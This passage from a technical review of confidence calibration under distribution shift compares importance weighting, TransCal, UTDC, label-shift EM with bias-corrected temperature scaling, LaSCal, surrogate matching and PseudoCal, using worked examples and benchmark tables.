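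| Average ECE on Office-Home | Source-fitted | Weighted | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 | −3% |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 | 65% |

Weighted temperature scaling was worse than the source temperature on six of the twelve transfers and worse than the raw network on five. Weighted Platt scaling was never worse than its source-fitted version, but that version had a higher average ECE than the raw network's 0.103. The gap between 98% and −3% for the same temperature method suggests that the problem is getting good weights for real images, though real shifts may also violate the two conditions.

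### TransCal

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, tried to make estimated weights less harmful. They had found that adaptation methods with higher target accuracy also tended to have higher ECE, so the networks people would want to use were the ones that most needed recalibration. Their method, TransCal, estimates the weights with logistic regression on an adapted network's features, then adds two corrections.

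The first raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, as in the square-root row of the earlier table. TransCal sets λ and the temperature together by minimizing the weighted ECE on held-out source data. Wang and colleagues call λ a bias-reducing parameter because smaller weights lower their upper bound on the error from misestimated weights. But in the example with correct weights, a λ below 1 introduces bias.

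The second correction is a control variate, which uses a quantity with a known average to steady an estimate. True weights average exactly 1 over the source. If the weights in a particular sample average 1.1, and samples with high average weights tend to give high error estimates, then this estimate is probably too high and TransCal lowers it. For an estimate u and a control t with known average τ, the corrected estimate is

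u* = u − [Cov(u, t) / Var(t)] × (t − τ).

If the correlation between u and t is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction of ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of it. TransCal then repeats the step with the share of correct source predictions as the control and assumes the average of this control equals the model's source confidence.

Parts of this are hard to justify in theory. The λ with the lowest estimated error may not have the most accurate estimate. Weights raised to a power may not average 1; in the earlier example, their square roots average 0.89. The identity applies to losses that are averages over examples, but ECE measures gaps between averages within bins.

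TransCal nevertheless did well in the original experiments. CDAN and MDD in the table are two methods for adapting the network. In VisDA the shift is from computer-generated images to real ones, and in ImageNet-Sketch it is from photographs to sketches.

| Data and adaptation method | Raw | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Oracle | Share recovered by TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
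| Office-Home, CDAN (9 transfers) | 0.268 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.135 | 0.062 | 31% |
| Office-Home, MDD (6 transfers) | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.116 | 0.061 | 52% |
| VisDA, MDD | 0.305 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 0.074 | 60% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, MDD | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.047 | 66% |

On Amazon product reviews, the only text test, TransCal lowered ECE from 0.092 to 0.059, while an oracle reached 0.022. TransCal did worse than the source temperature on only two of the nine Office-Home transfers, and by less than 0.01. The control variates mattered more than λ on these transfers, since average ECE was 0.186 without them and 0.145 without λ.

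### Worse than no calibration

In *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) reran Park and colleagues' method and TransCal, using the TransCal researchers' code, and got very different results. They were proposing a rival method, UTDC, which directly estimates accuracy on the target. They measured error with a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The table averages their results over three adaptation methods, or two for DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles.

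| Data | Raw | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.232 | 0.257 | 0.035 |
| VisDA | 0.316 | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.387 | 0.020 |
| DomainNet | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.246 | 0.012 |

The share recovered was negative for both weighted methods on all three datasets. For TransCal it was −88% on Office-Home, −76% on VisDA and −160% on DomainNet, and for Park and colleagues' method it was −67%, −2% and −9% on the same datasets. Of the 27 combinations of transfer and adaptation method on Office-Home, TransCal was worse than the raw network on 11 and Park and colleagues' method was worse on 9. The plain source temperature was never worse than the raw network on Office-Home, and it beat TransCal on 25 of the combinations.

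Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of transfers. Eight of TransCal's 11 failures were on transfers from product pictures, which were not among the nine Office-Home transfers in Wang and colleagues' main results. With an adaptation method close to theirs, TransCal's temperatures on these transfers were between 0.95 and 1.03, while the oracle's were between 2.24 and 3.49, so TransCal hardly corrected anything. The choice of transfers can't explain the disagreement on VisDA, where both papers used the same shift. But they used different adaptation methods, and TransCal's performance may depend heavily on which one comes before it.

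Penso and Goldberger attribute the failure to the weighting itself. An adapted network is still more accurate on the source than on the target, so a fit to source labels has to lower its accuracy estimate a lot to match the target. Weighting can do this only if the network tends to get the heavily weighted images wrong. On the transfer from artwork to clip art, they sorted the source images into five groups by weight and found about the same accuracy in every group, well above the accuracy on the target. In the earlier example, if accuracy on the hard inputs were also 95%, the weighted accuracy would stay at 0.95 whatever the weights were.

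The fitted temperatures are consistent with this explanation. Averaged over nine Office-Home transfers, the oracle's temperature was 2.86 and the source temperature was 1.87. TransCal's was 1.57 and Park and colleagues' was 1.46, so on average weighting lowered the temperature when it should have raised it.

Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), makes the same argument based on the same study, so it is not independent confirmation.

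### What the failures refute

If the weights are correct and both overlap and covariate shift hold, weighted source accuracy equals target accuracy, up to sampling noise. This identity is a theorem. Penso and Goldberger conclude that the assumption behind importance weighting is wrong, which is too strong as a claim about the identity. The two accuracies differed in the artwork experiment, so at least one of the three requirements had failed, but flat accuracy across the groups doesn't show which. In their audit of language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab likewise decline to infer conditional shift from the failure of one estimated set of weights.

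The features are a plausible cause. Even if the chance of each label given the *image* is the same in both domains, the chance given the *features* may differ. Suppose a network computes the same features for a photograph of a mug in the source and a drawing of a bucket in the target. Those features then go with "mug" in one domain and "bucket" in the other, which is conditional shift. Adaptation makes the overlap condition easier to meet, but it can violate the condition that the chance of each label given the features is the same in both domains.

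If the source and target features matched perfectly, the discriminator could not tell source images from target images. It would give every image a probability of 0.5 and therefore a weight of 1. The effective sample size would be as large as possible, and the weighted fit would return the source temperature, however far accuracy had fallen. A low effective sample size is therefore a useful sign that a weighted fit relies on too few labels, but a high value is not evidence that the weights are right.

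## Correcting for changed class frequencies without labels

Importance weighting under covariate shift needs a density ratio for every input, and those ratios proved hard to estimate for images. Label shift is an easier problem. It changes only the class frequencies, so one ratio per class is enough.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank that uses a model to sort customers' messages and passes a message to a human if the model is less than 90% confident. When the bank chose this threshold, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are. If complaints and other messages each still read as they did before, this is pure label shift, and the bank can calculate how far off each confidence score is.

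### Multiplying the odds

Let p(y) be the frequency of class y in the source and q(y) its frequency in the target. By Bayes' rule, the source probability of class y given input x is proportional to p(y) P(x | y), and the target probability is proportional to q(y) P(x | y). Under label shift P(x | y) is the same in both, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, which gives

q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) / Σ w(k) p(k | x), where w(y) = q(y) / p(y).

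The sum over all classes k makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the bank, w is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for complaints and 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3 for everything else. With two classes, the sum cancels from the odds, so the new odds of a complaint are 4 / (2/3) = 6 times the original odds. A message with a score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 9, so its corrected score is 0.90.

The correction changes which messages go to a human. The message at 0.60 used to need human review and now just meets the threshold for skipping it. A message with a complaint score of 0.05 used to pass as "not a complaint" with 95% confidence. Its corrected score is 0.24, so confidence that it is not a complaint falls to 76% and a human should now read it.

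Multiplying the odds by 6 adds ln 6 = 1.79 to the logit. The intercept in Platt scaling can make this shift, but temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, whereas the correction moves that score to 0.86. The correction can also change accuracy because it can change the predicted class. For example, a message scored at 0.20 moves to 0.60 and becomes a predicted complaint.

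All of this assumes that the scores were calibrated on the source. If only 40% of the messages scored 0.60 were complaints before the outage, the right score afterwards is 0.80, not 0.90. So the bank should recalibrate on source labels before multiplying the odds.

### Estimating the new frequencies

The bank doesn't know that complaints have risen to 40%, because nobody has labeled the new messages. Suppose 80% of complaints and 5% of other messages contain the word "refund", and the model uses only this word. In the source data, 64% of messages with the word and 2.3% of those without it were complaints, and the model gives exactly these scores. After the outage, 35% of messages contain the word.

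Averaging the model's scores over the new messages gives 24%. This is too low, because each score still assumes the old rate of 10%. Saerens and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2002, an expectation-maximization (EM) procedure. As Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe it, the procedure starts from the source frequencies and repeats two steps:

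1. Correct every prediction with the formula above, using the current estimate of the target frequencies.
2. Average the corrected predictions for each class, and use these averages as the next estimate.

In the example, the estimate rises from 10% to 24%, 33%, 37% and 39%, and settles at 40%. The corrected scores are then 0.91 and 0.12, and their average is also 40%, so another round changes nothing. EM searches for the class frequencies that make the unlabeled data most likely. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

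Lipton and colleagues' 2018 method instead estimates the new class frequencies from how often the model gives each answer. On labeled source data, the model marks 80% of complaints and 5% of other messages as complaints. If the complaint rate in the target data is q, the model should mark a share of 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) of the target messages as complaints. It actually marks 35%, so q = 0.40. With more classes, this becomes a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each answer.

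The confusion-matrix method only counts answers, so it works even if the scores are badly calibrated, but it becomes unstable when the model is weak. Solving for q here requires dividing by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the model caught 30% of complaints and wrongly marked 20% of other messages, the divisor would be 0.10, and a sampling error of two percentage points in the share of messages marked as complaints would become an error of 20 points in q.

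Neither method can determine whether the shift is label shift. The same unlabeled data also fit covariate shift, as with the coughing patients in the first section. Under covariate shift, the original scores would still be right, and the correction would create an error of 0.27 by raising a score of 0.64 to 0.91.

### Why temperature scaling is not enough

EM relies on the model's probabilities, so Alexandari and colleagues tested how much it gains from recalibrating on the source first. They compared temperature scaling with a version that has an extra parameter for each class:

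new probabilities = softmax(z / T + b),

where b is a list with one bias per class. They call this bias-corrected temperature scaling, or BCTS. With two classes it is the same as Platt scaling.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 under the most extreme simulated shift, with 8,000 source labels and 8,000 unlabeled target images. Each entry is the median squared error of the estimated weights w(y). The confusion-matrix column shows results for a version that uses average probabilities instead of hard answers.

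| Recalibration on the source | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| BCTS | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Without class biases, EM was far worse than the confusion matrix, but with them it was almost five times as accurate. Temperature scaling hardly helped, although it and BCTS had nearly the same ECE on unshifted data (1.0% and 0.9%). ECE measures only the confidence in the top class, so it can miss when a classifier gives one class too much probability and another too little.

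BCTS fits a bias for each class. At the minimum of the log loss, the derivative with respect to each bias is zero, which happens only when the predicted probabilities for that class add up to the number of source examples in the class. BCTS therefore makes the average prediction for every class match its true frequency in the source examples. Temperature scaling has one parameter and can satisfy only one condition, the one on average logits from the section on temperature scaling, so its average prediction for a class can remain far from the true frequency.

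Suppose 10% of the bank's source messages are complaints but the model's average score is 15%. If the bank runs EM on unchanged data, starting from the true 10%, the first round returns 15% and later rounds raise the estimate further. Alexandari and colleagues prove that EM keeps its starting frequencies on unchanged data only if those frequencies equal the model's average predictions.

The choice of starting point for EM can greatly affect accuracy. In one test on retinal photographs that show five grades of diabetic eye disease, the share of healthy eyes was lowered from 73% in the source data to 50%. With temperature scaling, EM raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points when it started from the average predictions, but lowered it by 65 points when it started from the true label frequencies. With BCTS, EM raised accuracy by about 4.7 points from either starting point, as one would expect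 if the average predictions agree with the true label frequencies.

On CIFAR-100, under the mildest shift and with the largest samples, a regularized version of the confusion-matrix method had a lower error than EM with class biases (0.073 against 0.088). Alexandari and colleagues measured ECE and log loss only on unshifted data, so their experiments show that EM recovers the class frequencies and improves accuracy, but not how much calibration it restores on the target.

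### LaSCal

One can also use the estimated weights to estimate the calibration error. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) does this separately for each class and each range of scores.

The bank's messages with "refund" have a score of 0.64. In the source, 8% of all messages were complaints containing the word. Complaints are now four times as common, so 32% of target messages should be complaints containing it. Since 35% of target messages contain the word, about 0.32 / 0.35 = 91% of those should be complaints, and the score is 0.27 too low. The same calculation for the remaining messages gives 12%, against a score of 2.3%. Weighting the two gaps by the number of messages gives a calibration error of 0.16 without using target labels.

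LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes this estimate. Rescaling by a temperature never changes the model's answers, but a single temperature usually can't undo a change in class frequencies. In the example, raising 0.64 to 0.91 requires T = 0.24, while raising 0.023 to 0.12 requires T = 1.91.

The researchers trained or calibrated models on data with unequal class frequencies and tested them on data with equal ones. In CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, the rarest class has a tenth as many source images as the most common one. Of the other two datasets, one contains Amazon reviews with star ratings and the other contains photographs from wildlife cameras. The table shows a squared calibration error, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four models per dataset.

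| Data | Raw | Source temperature | EM with BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Wildlife cameras | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal beat the source temperature for all 16 models. EM with BCTS did worse than the source temperature for three of them, though it had the lower average on two of the four datasets. The comparison may be unfair to EM, because Popordanoska and colleagues describe it as calibrating on the source, and it isn't clear that the reported EM results include the final odds correction.

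The large improvement on CIFAR-100-LT also calls for some caution. The researchers noticed that LaSCal's temperatures there were much higher than those of other methods, and suggest the optimization may be the cause. A very high temperature pushes all 100 class probabilities towards 1%. If the target classes are equally frequent, 1% is the base rate of each class, so the predictions are calibrated but uninformative. A proper scoring rule would show whether this happened, but the main comparison reports only calibration error.

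The method estimated calibration error well on tissue scans with and without tumors. The source had five negative scans for every positive one, and the estimate stayed close to the true error even when the target had four positives for every negative. The method needed about 4,000 samples to be accurate and tended to overstate the error with fewer. The result also depends on the weights. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, the earlier paper on the same estimator, reports better estimates when the researchers supplied the true class ratios.

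### How many target examples the correction needs

The odds correction has few unknowns, so it should need little target data. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) work out how much it needs when there are two classes. Their method first recalibrates on plentiful labeled source data by sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with the frequency of the positive class in its bin. It then multiplies the odds by a factor based on class frequencies counted in a small labeled target sample.

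Error here is the average squared gap between the recalibrated probability and the true target frequency at that score. To keep the error below ε, the two-step method needs on the order of 1/ε target labels, provided there are enough source labels. Fitting the bins on target labels alone needs on the order of ε^(−3/2). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 labels against 1,000. The two-step method needs fewer because its target labels only have to determine one number, the frequency of one class, instead of a whole curve.

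This rate is better than that of binning. A method that fits a fixed curve, such as Platt scaling, can also reach a rate close to 1/ε if its curve has the right shape.

Sun and colleagues simulated a shift in which the frequency of one class fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels. They split the error into miscalibration and the information lost when different scores end up in the same bin.

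| Method | Miscalibration | Lost information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins fitted on source labels | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Bins fitted on target labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Odds correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Source bins, then odds correction | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

The combined method removed 82% of the error left by source recalibration. Fitting on the 100 target labels alone gave fairly good calibration but allowed only four or five bins, which lost most of the information in the scores. The odds correction alone did worse than source recalibration alone because the raw scores were not calibrated.

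This method uses target labels only to count classes. Sun and colleagues show that estimating the frequencies from unlabeled inputs, as the confusion-matrix method does, gives the same rate. Under label shift, a deployer can therefore replace labels with unlabeled examples, with a constant-factor loss that may be large if the model separates the classes poorly.

### Typed decision models

EM needs source class frequencies, and a general-purpose model that never trained on the task has none. In an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, Iqbal and colleagues studied this problem in typed decision models, which return probabilities over a list of options supplied by the caller rather than generating text. The main model they studied is Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that its vendor describes as calibrated.

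They approximated the source frequencies with Jev's average prediction on a development set, which requires no labels. They then resampled the test examples of five public datasets to imitate 50 sets of class frequencies, and compared Jev's ECE with and without EM.

| Dataset | Jev's ECE without shift | Change from EM under shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news sentiment | 0.095 | −2.7 |
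| Hate speech | 0.279 | −1.8 |
| Question types | 0.042 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Assistant requests, CLINC150 | 0.007 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Assistant requests, HWU64 | 0.036 | +0.1 (not significant) |

EM consistently helped on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, financial news and hate speech. Across five other sets of simulated shifts, the reduction was 1.7 to 2.5 points on financial news and 1.8 to 2.5 on hate speech.

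On the financial dataset, EM worked better when it started from Jev's average prediction than when it started from the true class frequencies. In an additional analysis, Jev's ECE under shift was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 when EM started from the average prediction, and 0.172 when it started from the true frequencies. This matches the result on the retinal photographs. In the financial dataset 59.5% of the sentences are neutral, but Jev's average prediction for that class was only 41.0%. When EM starts from the true frequencies, it treats this standing bias against "neutral" as a change in the data.

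By the same logic, EM with the stand-in leaves that existing bias in place, and most of Jev's error was there before any shift. On hate speech, EM lowered the average ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Fitting BCTS on labeled development data from the source and then running EM lowered it to 0.071, so EM alone achieved about 9% of that reduction. For a bank with old labeled messages, recalibrating on them matters more than running EM.

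EM also can't fix a probability of zero, since zero times any weight is still zero. Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, and Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

Resampling leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged, so these are the best conditions for EM. Natural shifts are harder for EM to correct. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of language-model judges, where the task itself changed, the EM correction made results worse.

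Iqbal and colleagues also tested a confidence threshold like the bank's. They set it so that Jev would answer only the 80% of development examples on which it was most confident. Across 200 moderate shifts, without any correction, the average error rate on the examples Jev answered rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. The share of examples it answered changed by at most 1.9 percentage points on any dataset.

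Results for individual shifts varied widely around these averages. A single change in class frequencies raised the error rate among accepted answers by up to 22 points for Jev on hate speech and by up to 35 points for one of the open models on financial news. Iqbal and colleagues advise rechecking thresholds on target data.

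## Using the model's own predictions on unlabeled target images

Importance weighting still fits the temperature to the model's answers on source images, where adapted networks are usually more accurate than on the target. The alternative is to run the model on the target images and measure its confidence there. Confidence can be measured without labels, so only the accuracy on the target has to be inferred. A later section applies the same idea to language models, using agreement among sampled answers to infer accuracy.

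### How an error in the accuracy estimate reaches the temperature

The model from the section on temperature scaling makes every prediction with a logit margin of 4. It is right on 90% of source images and 70% of target images, so the source temperature is 1.82 and the correct target temperature is 4.72. If a deployer estimates the target accuracy as 80%, ten points too high, and picks the temperature that makes average confidence equal to this estimate, the result is T = 4 / logit(0.80) = 2.89 and a confidence of 0.80 on every image.

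The ECE is then 0.10, equal to the error in the accuracy estimate. The source temperature would leave an ECE of 0.20, so even this poor estimate halves the ECE. An estimate ten points too low would give T = 9.87, which is much further from the correct temperature, but the ECE would again be 0.10.

The same ten-point error makes calibration worse if the shift is mild. If target accuracy were 85%, the source temperature would give an ECE of only 0.05, and recalibrating to an estimate of 95% would double it. The estimate helps only if it is closer to the true accuracy than the old confidence is, which is hardest when the shift is small.

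Even a perfect estimate of average accuracy only guarantees the right average confidence. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a case in which this is enough for full calibration. Graph neural networks classify points in a network, such as linked products, partly from data about their neighbors. In Bahi's simplified model, a shift changes the chance that an answer with margin t is correct from σ(t) to σ(κt), with the same κ at every margin. A temperature of 1/κ then restores calibration exactly.

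### Estimating target accuracy

Penso and Goldberger's method, UTDC, estimates accuracy for the target as a whole and then spreads the estimate over levels of confidence:

1. Estimate the target accuracy without labels, and divide it by the source accuracy.
2. Sort the labeled source predictions by confidence into bins of equal size, and multiply the accuracy in each bin by this ratio.
3. Sort the target predictions into the same number of bins, and compute the average confidence in each bin at many candidate temperatures.
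4. Choose the temperature with the smallest average gap between these confidences and the accuracies from step 2.

If source accuracy is 90% and estimated target accuracy is 72%, the method multiplies each bin's source accuracy by 0.8, so a bin with 95% accuracy on the source gets 76% on the target. This assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion at every confidence level.

For step 1, Penso and Goldberger made 50 altered copies of the labeled source images by cropping, flipping, blurring and so on. They measured the network's accuracy on each copy and the statistical distance between the copy and the original, then fitted a straight line relating the two. They used this line to estimate the network's accuracy on the target from the target's distance to the source.

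They also tried average thresholded confidence (ATC), a simpler estimator from Garg and colleagues. ATC finds the confidence threshold at which the share of source predictions above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target predictions above that threshold as the estimated target accuracy. Suppose source accuracy is 90%, and 90% of source predictions have a confidence above 0.62. If only 75% of target predictions exceed 0.62, the estimated target accuracy is 75%. Both estimators were off by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset.

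The table extends the results from the section on importance weighting, using the same averages and equal-sized bins. It also includes a version of UTDC that uses the true target accuracy in step 1.

| Data | Raw | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | UTDC | UTDC, true accuracy | Oracle | Share recovered by UTDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.232 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 56% |
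| Office-31 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 75% |
| VisDA | 0.316 | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 72% |
| DomainNet | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 31% |

Penso and Goldberger overstate UTDC's performance, especially on DomainNet, when they describe it as almost as good as the oracle. With the true accuracy, UTDC would have recovered 99% of the gap on VisDA, so nearly all of its remaining error there came from the accuracy estimate. On DomainNet, the true accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered to only 47%. The rest of the error there must come from the assumption that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin.

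UTDC also did well on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, with an average on Office-Home within about 0.01 of the oracle's for each of the three adaptation methods. With one of these methods, its average temperature was 2.50, higher than the source's 1.87 but still below the oracle's 2.86.

On Office-Home, UTDC calibrated worse than the source temperature on four of the 27 combinations of transfer and adaptation method, and worse than the raw network on one. On Office-31, it calibrated worse than the raw network on five of 18 combinations. All five were transfers between webcam and DSLR pictures, where the raw ECE was already below 0.03. These cases show the mild-shift problem from the worked example.

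### Matching the target to altered source images

An earlier method skips the accuracy estimate and reuses a temperature fitted on a labeled dataset where the model is about as confident as on the target. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) made five copies of 5,000 held-out ImageNet images, each more pixelated than the last. Pixelation does not change the labels, so they could fit a temperature on the original set and on each copy. For a new target, the method computes the model's average confidence before temperature scaling, finds the set with the closest average, and uses that set's temperature.

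Suppose the average confidence is 0.90 on the clean images and 0.75 at the third level of pixelation, and the fitted temperatures are 1.3 and 1.9. A target with an average confidence of 0.76 would get a temperature of 1.9. All the fitting happens in advance. Using 100 target images gave about the same results as using the full set.

The method assumes that if the model is equally confident on two sets of images, it is also equally overconfident on them. This seems reasonable when the target is another kind of corruption. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with noise, blur and similar damage, matching had a lower ECE at every intensity than the source temperature or either importance-weighted method. The table shows results on other shifts. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set built to resemble the original, and "pooled" is a variant that fits one temperature on all six sets together, without target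 images.

| Data | Raw | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Matched | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.223 | 0.161 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.107 | 0.159 |
| Office-Home (12 transfers) | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.113 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| VisDA (6 adaptation methods) | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.272 | 0.172 | 0.141 |

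Salvador and colleagues did not include an oracle recalibrated with target labels, so we can't calculate what share of the oracle's improvement matching recovered. Matching helped a lot on sketches, but on Office-Home it did worse than the network without recalibration on seven of the 12 transfers.

The individual results suggest why. On four transfers, matching gave the same ECE as the source temperature to two decimals of a percentage point, almost certainly because the closest match was the unaltered source set. In one of these, from artwork to clip art, the ECE was 0.281 with matching and 0.279 without any correction. The network was badly overconfident on clip art, but its average confidence was apparently close to that on the unaltered artwork, so the method detected no shift.

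On both Office-Home and VisDA, the pooled variant, which uses no information about the target, had a lower average ECE than matching, which uses the target's average confidence.

### Making wrong answers by blending images

A deployer without source data can't use altered source images. Treating the model's predictions on target images as true labels (pseudo-labels) fails as a substitute because every prediction then counts as correct. The log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence toward 1 and the ECE toward the model's error rate.

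Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *PseudoCal* that fitting the temperature on a network's pseudo-labels can make calibration worse. One of their networks classified 53.0% of clip-art images correctly and had an ECE of 0.098 before recalibration. Fitting the temperature on its pseudo-labels raised the ECE to 0.470, and filtering the pseudo-labels lowered this only to 0.454.

To fit a useful temperature, the artificial data must include wrong answers. PseudoCal creates them by blending pairs of target images:

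1. Run the model on the target images and record its predicted classes.
2. Pair images with different predicted classes and blend their pixels, 65% from one and 35% from the other.
3. Label each blend with the predicted class of the 65% image.
4. Run the model on the blends and fit a temperature as if these labels were true.

The idea relies on the cluster assumption, that images of the same class lie close together and the boundaries between classes run through regions with few images. A model that has learned this structure is usually right about images far from a boundary and more often wrong about images near one. Blending in 35% of an image from another class is enough to push an image near the boundary across it, so the blend counts as a wrong answer, while an image deep inside its class stays there and its blend counts as right.

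For example, suppose a linear two-class model gives one image a margin of 4 and another a margin of 4 for the opposite class. A blend of 65% of the first and 35% of the second has a margin of 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 4 = 1.2, so the predicted class stays the same. If the first image's margin is only 1, the blend's margin is 0.65 − 1.4 = −0.75, and the prediction flips. The model's right answers on blends therefore come mostly from images it classified by a wide margin, and its wrong answers mostly from images it classified by a narrow one.

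The table averages ECE over three adaptation methods for networks of 34 to 101 layers. The "share recovered" column refers to PseudoCal.

| Data | Raw | Source temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | PseudoCal | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.178 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 57% |
| Office-31 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 68% |
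| VisDA | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 80% |
| DomainNet | 0.138 | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.171 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 75% |

These averages cover 36 results, one for each combination of target domain and adaptation method. PseudoCal was worse than the source temperature in seven of them and worse than the raw network in one. In all seven cases where the source temperature did better, it already had an ECE of about 0.05 or less.

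The method also worked when class frequencies changed, recovering 65% of the gap on a version of Office-Home where some source classes are missing from the target. For a vision transformer on one DomainNet transfer, it recovered 75% of the gap in ECE and 73% of the gap in Brier score.

PseudoCal was less effective for labeling every pixel of street scenes. With training images from the video game GTA5, its ECE was 0.057, compared with 0.046 for the source temperature. With a different set of synthetic images, it did better than the source temperature but recovered only 22% of the gap. Using a single temperature may be part of the problem. *DA-Cal* (2026), which presents a later method for the same task, calls using one temperature for all images unrealistic when source and target differ a lot.

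Hu and colleagues also checked how often the model was right on both a blend and the image that makes up 65% of it, or wrong on both, judging the image by its true label. The rate was 61% to 66% on nine tasks, which they consider high. This is weak evidence, because unrelated results could agree just as often. On one task, the rate was 63% and the model was right on 80% of the images. If it were also right on 80% of the blends, and the two were unrelated, they would agree 68% of the time. The method can still work without this agreement, because fitting a temperature only requires about the right proportion of correct answers at each level of confidence.

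That proportion depends on the blending ratio. As the ratio gets closer to 50:50, more blends count as wrong, which raises the temperature. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 60:40 and 70:30 worked best, but they needed target labels to check this. A deployer who uses 65:35 on new data in effect assumes that the model makes about as many mistakes there as it did on these benchmarks.

### When the model is confidently wrong

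Suppose a network trained on photographs confidently classifies drawings of buckets as mugs. The prediction stays "mug" even when an image of a chair is blended in at 35%, so PseudoCal counts it as correct. ATC also counts it as correct because its confidence is above the threshold. Surrogate matching relies on average confidence, which these mistakes do not lower. All three calculations would be the same if the drawings really were mugs, which is the two-world problem from the first section.

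PseudoCal's results on ImageNet-Sketch show how much this can matter. Hu and colleagues tested two networks that other methods had adapted to the sketches without source data, so they had no source temperature for comparison.

| Accuracy on sketches | Raw ECE | PseudoCal | Oracle | Gap between raw and oracle closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.347 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 87% |
| 22% | 0.589 | 0.478 | 0.059 | 21% |

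If the second network was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 81%. Hu and colleagues write that PseudoCal calibrates well on this task even though only about 30% of the pseudo-labels are correct, but this is true only of the first network. They do warn that the method may fail when pseudo-labels are little better than random.

Bahi tested a method similar to UTDC on graphs. It takes the lower of two accuracy estimates, one from ATC and one from how often predictions agree after small changes to the input, and sets the temperature so that average confidence equals that estimate. On a simulated shift, it lowered ECE from 0.191 with the source temperature to 0.100. The oracle reached 0.024, so the method achieved 54% of the oracle's reduction.

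On five real graphs with noise added to the data, the method was always worse calibrated than the raw model. In the worst case, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432, almost exactly the 43-point error in the estimate. A single temperature fitted on target labels reduced the ECE to 0.024 or less on all five graphs, so the errors in estimated accuracy were the only problem.

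These results don't refute UTDC's results on images, since according to Bahi both estimators were developed mainly for images and text. But Dogah cites a more general finding by Guillory and colleagues that accuracy estimates based on confidence get worse under natural shifts.

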